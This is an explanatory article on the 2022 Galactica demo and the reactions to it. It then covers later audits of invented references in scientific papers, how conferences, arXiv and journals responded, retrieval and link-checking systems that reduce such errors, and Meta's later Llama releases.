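In a newsletter letter titled *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng described the research as impressive, praised the developers for responding quickly, and asked for less vitriol towards people who were doing their best. He would still have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo opened, perhaps through trials with limited access. Ng thought part of the reaction came from distrust of Meta over its record on polarisation and disinformation. He compared Meta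 with Stability AI, a smaller company that had released the image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and met little criticism. He did not consider the difference in treatment unfair, because a company's record matters and large companies can push a product to far more people.

Taylor came to much the same view of Meta's reputation. He told Lambert that people still had the 2016 American election in mind, and that the breakthrough for language models was always going to come from a company with a less controversial past. Distrust of Meta probably explains why the reaction was so fierce, but it does not affect whether the criticisms were correct, because a citation to a nonexistent paper is equally useless whichever company's model produces it.

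The argument continued in August 2024, when LeCun told Black, "In simple terms, *YOU* killed it", and Black replied that LeCun had killed it himself by overpromising. Naik reported both remarks and sided mostly with Black. By LeCun's own account, the team closed the demo because the reaction distressed them, so the critics did contribute to the closure. That does not make them responsible for it, and the reaction would probably have been milder if LeCun had described Galactica as a predictive keyboard from the start.

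### What Taylor and Pineau said later

Taylor conceded more than LeCun did. In remarks from November 2023 that Willison reposted, he admitted that an overstretched team had released a base model "without checks". He said that its eight members had "lost situational awareness" at the launch. They had foreseen the likely criticisms but lost sight of them under the workload. They had also assumed good faith, expecting people to take the disclaimers seriously and explore what the model could do, "warts and all". Taylor said the demo was instead a "free goal" for journalists, who asked about things outside its domain, but he acknowledged that "we should have known better".

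This account amounts to conceding most of what Ng and Hendrycks had asked for, which was more checking before release. The remark about journalists is less convincing because Black and Davis had asked about science.

A year later Taylor was more defiant, telling Lambert that the criticism was "obviously overblown", although the team had probably taken too much risk. He thought that if history were rerun several times, the launch would sometimes have succeeded. He also doubted that a better model would have made any difference, even one trained further on human preferences.

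Pineau said in 2023 that Meta would now "manage the release", but she defended the model. She told VentureBeat that it hallucinated less than others. Meta's published tests do not settle whether this is true, but even if it were, it would not have answered Black. He was checking Galactica's references against the real literature, and a scientist cannot use an invented reference even if another model would have invented more.

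The demo may also have invented more than it had to. Taylor told Lambert that the team had raised its temperature to 0.7 to improve the prose, though this made citations less accurate. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most probable next token. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the right word in a title has a probability of 60% and a wrong one has 40%. The model almost always picks the right word when the temperature is close to zero, but picks the wrong one about 36% of the time at 0.7.

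Taylor therefore blamed the false references more on the implementation than on an inability of language models to cite. That is probably right for papers the model had learned fairly well. For obscure ones, the most probable title could itself be made up, and a lower temperature would only have made the model produce it more consistently.

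## Did the warnings come true, and what did the withdrawal change?

In November 2022, Michael Black predicted that generated text would slip into real submissions, that authors would credit researchers with papers those researchers never wrote, and that other authors would copy the false citations. All of this has since happened, though the evidence points to more popular models than Galactica as the source.

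### Invented references since 2022

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count of invented references. The researchers checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. They searched for each cited title in two scholarly databases, cleaned up the titles that had no match and searched again, then tried Google Scholar. A title that still had no match might be invented, but it might also contain a misprint or belong to a work that no database covers. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the share of unmatched titles before ChatGPT as the normal error rate and counted only the excess as invented.

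| Archive | Main subjects | References checked | Estimated share invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | Medicine and biology | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

The share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022, rose in 2023 and climbed fastest from mid-2024. If the trend continued to the end of 2025, the four archives received about 147,000 invented references that year. Most of the affected papers had only a few, which suggests that the invented references came more from authors who accepted a model's suggestions without checking them all than from a few people submitting entirely fake papers.

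This method cannot show that any particular reference is invented, and it attributes any rise in unmatched titles after 2022 to language models, even if something else made titles harder to match. But papers whose wording showed more signs of AI assistance also had more unmatched references, which an unrelated cause would not easily explain. The method also misses invented references that use a real title. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, describes a reference in which the title and venue were real but every listed author was wrong, though all were prominent scholars in the field. The study confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

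Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a second large audit, which The Lancet published in May 2026. The team found at least one invented reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). It found 4,046 such references in 2,810 articles. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were fake, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* from the University of Eastern Finland, the university of one of the audit's co-authors.

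Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their results differ widely. The papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled there had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. Topaz and colleagues found invented references in only one paper in several hundred. Part of the difference probably comes from which references were checked. Practical Neurology notes that Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier, the number that the database gives each article, and an invented paper often has none. They also estimated how many of the references they flagged were really invented, but not how many invented references they missed. Their Lancet figures are therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' figures may be closer to the truth, but they depend on the normal error rate having stayed the same.

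"Flood" fits the growth and the absolute numbers, but not the share of references. Outside SSRN, even the higher estimate is at most about one in 250.

There is less systematic evidence for Black's other two predictions. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how Sarah Richardson, a professor who had seen invented citations in students' work, was surprised when a journal editor told her about one involving her own research. When Zhao and colleagues could match the people named on an invented reference to real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than the people named on comparable genuine references. Galactica had similarly given Black the names of real specialists. As for copying, Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that several papers cite but nobody can find. Some of the references in the Lancet audit had already reached systematic reviews,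 which doctors use to decide on treatment.

Peer review has stopped few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, had found them by scanning 4,841 accepted papers. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identifies nearly 300 affected papers from 2024 and 2025 at three computational linguistics conferences, half of them at EMNLP 2025.

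Many of these authors study language models for a living and must have known that the models hallucinate. If they still did not check their references, Meta's one-line warning under each text would probably have done little for other users.

### What conferences, archives and journals did

Software turned out to find invented references much more easily than reviewers did. For its 2026 meeting, the machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) used a program that extracted every reference and looked it up in bibliographic databases and on the web. The program raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference and allowed appeals.

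The organisers of ACL 2026, a computational-linguistics conference, went further and rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted. They said the rule applied whether a person or a model had made up the reference. The authors had to go through the normal resubmission process, even though some may already have booked travel.

arXiv began to penalise authors directly. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for anyone whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked model output, 404 Media reported. An invented reference can be enough. After the year is up, some authors must first get their work through peer review elsewhere, and usually regain normal access after three such papers, arXiv's scientific director Steinn Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026). Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted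 that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Their doubt seems justified. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv had been getting past its moderators, although those moderators were not there to audit reference lists.

Journals have been slower. At the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles. *谁的锅* ("Whose fault?"; 李 and 梅, 2026) describes some prominent retractions. In July 2026, PNAS retracted a commentary whose two authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references. They did not check the result, and most of the dozen or so references were untraceable. Looking up the identifiers in the database would have given them the right titles.

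### How much of this came from Galactica?

Galactica probably produced almost none of these fabricated references. Neither of the two large audits can identify the model behind a reference, but the timing does not fit Galactica. Its weights became public in November 2022, and the steepest rise began about a year and a half later. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which supply citations automatically. By then Galactica was old, its largest version needed expensive hardware, and researchers had easier tools, such as Copilot, which was used in the PNAS case.

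LeCun had asked what harm Galactica had done, and none has been documented. But Black had warned about this kind of tool in general, and other such tools later caused the damage to the literature that he described. Closing the demo did not prevent that damage. ChatGPT opened to the public 13 days later, could also write a reference list on request, and soon had far more users than a site for scientists was likely to attract.

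### Could language models handle scientific knowledge after all?

Some critics had doubted that any language model, not just Galactica, could be a reliable way to explore the scientific literature. Chirag Shah thought such models could not "in principle" do what people hoped. The best evidence against this view comes from systems that combine a language model with the components Galactica lacked.

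*OpenScholar* (2024) presents a system that retrieves scientific papers before it writes an answer. Experts compared its answers with 108 written by other experts. They preferred the system's answers 51% of the time when it used its own model, which has 8 billion parameters, a fifteenth as many as the largest Galactica. They preferred its answers 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Without retrieval, GPT-4o's answers were preferred only 31% of the time and often included inaccurate or non-existent citations. Retrieval thus made more difference than size, which supports Taylor and colleagues' view that retrieval was the natural next step.

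Newer systems can avoid invented references almost completely. *BizSage* (2026) describes a research system for business studies that produced 894 citations in twenty literature surveys, none of which its developers found to be invented. Two rival systems produced five and two invented citations. But about 40% of the valid citations from one rival, InternAgent-1.5, were to papers in unrelated fields. Checking that a paper exists does not catch this error. It also misses relevant papers that don't support the sentences citing them, a fault that Zhao and colleagues consider more common and harder to detect. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that no widely used survey generator certifies its references as free of inventions and misattributions.

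Access to the web does not guarantee real sources either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems gave as sources. It counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Between 3% and 13% failed both tests, though some of these pages may once have existed, since the archive is incomplete. Systems that write long research reports did worse overall than models that run a single search, but the rate was 13.3% for Google's and only 3.5% for OpenAI's.

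The same researchers then gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, also ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may be lower. The improvement came from checking the output, which the Galactica demo did not do.

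Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly. When asked for Fermat's Last Theorem, Galactica's demo gave a false statement about divisibility. Language models have since learned to write proofs that are accepted by Lean, a program that rejects any step that does not follow, so a model can make mistakes and correct them. People still have to check that the opening statement is the right theorem, which is where Galactica went wrong, but reading one statement takes far less work than reading the proof.

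The checker makes such a proof reliable, but it cannot find one. The language model has to supply the steps, and all of them must be correct. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such systems handle only the form of scientific writing. That view is more convincing as a warning about models that answer from their weights alone.

Even there, some models now rarely guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall of facts in several fields, including science, law and health. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In October 2026 the three lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. If each model failed to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, Argon would give one or two wrong answers and Command A+ about six.

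A model can have a low rate of confident guessing and still know a lot. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score on the October page, a measure that rewards correct answers and penalises false ones. Frequent confident guessing is therefore avoidable in models that predict text, which was not clear in 2022, though even the model with the lowest rate still does it sometimes.

### Why people welcomed ChatGPT

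Early users noticed that ChatGPT also stated falsehoods fluently. OpenAI admitted the problem in its announcement and called it "challenging" to fix, VentureBeat reported. The service still had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. This surprised LeCun, who told Forbes a year after the launch that people had treated ChatGPT like the "second coming of the messiah" (Nolan, *ChatGPT was treated like the 'second coming of the messiah'*).

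Meta and OpenAI both warned users, so disclosure does not explain the difference. Joelle Pineau said that Galactica's hallucinations would hardly have been news a year later, but ChatGPT was released in the same month as Galactica, so greater familiarity with hallucinations does not explain the difference either.

Further training explains part of the difference. Galactica was a base model, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. ChatGPT was much more likely to refuse a user who asked for the benefits of eating glass, so journalists had fewer shocking examples. The training did much less to prevent invented references. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which language models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they suggested. Scientists who tried ChatGPT as they had tried Galactica would have had similar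 complaints.

Most people used it for other things, and someone who wants a poem or a polite email loses little if the model is weak on citations. Meta had invited scientists to ask Galactica about science, and they could see within minutes that the answers about their own work were wrong. They could also judge the demo against the promise of a paper "with relevant references", which it could not meet.

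The effect of distrust of Meta is harder to separate from the other causes. The company had already received bad press in the summer of 2022 for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot whose replies were at times incoherent, offensive or conspiratorial (Fortune, 2023). BlenderBot's chat format was not enough to win people over, but it was also a poor model, so its reception is weak evidence that Meta's name alone put people off. Llama is a better comparison. It was also a base model from Meta that could hallucinate, yet researchers received it enthusiastically three months after Galactica. Meta released Llama without a public demo and without promising that it would write papers. Meta's reputation may have made the reaction to Galactica harsher, but the way Meta presented the model and the lack of further training probably mattered more.

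### The effect on Meta

In January 2023 Fortune linked the poor reception of BlenderBot and Galactica to how little Meta was saying about generative AI in its own products. But on 24 February the company announced Llama, in versions of up to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) described this as "publicly releasing" the model, but researchers had to apply for the weights. LeCun explained this restriction by recalling the reaction to Galactica, which people had said would "destroy the fabric of society".

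His explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Meta had already made researchers apply for the largest version of OPT in May 2022, six months before Galactica. The form was a return to that practice, and Galactica, which had no form, was the exception.

The restriction also failed. VentureBeat noted that a week after the release, someone posted a download link for Llama's weights on the message board 4chan. Anyone could then get the weights, as they could with Galactica, but this time without Meta's permission.

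Meta then became more open. If the reaction to Galactica made it more cautious about sharing weights, that caution lasted about five months. In July 2023 Meta made Llama 2 free, including for commercial use, which Galactica's licence forbids. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress", Fortune reported. According to Fast Company, LeCun had often seen Meta hold back its technology for fear of lawsuits and public anger. He accepted that some people would abuse Llama 2, and Meta released it anyway, this time with a guide to responsible use.

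Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has left the company. In November 2025 he told colleagues that he planned to leave and found a start-up, according to Smith (2025), in *The rise of Yann LeCun*. By October 2026 he had left and was discussing his plans for the new company, AMI Labs, in an interview with Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.
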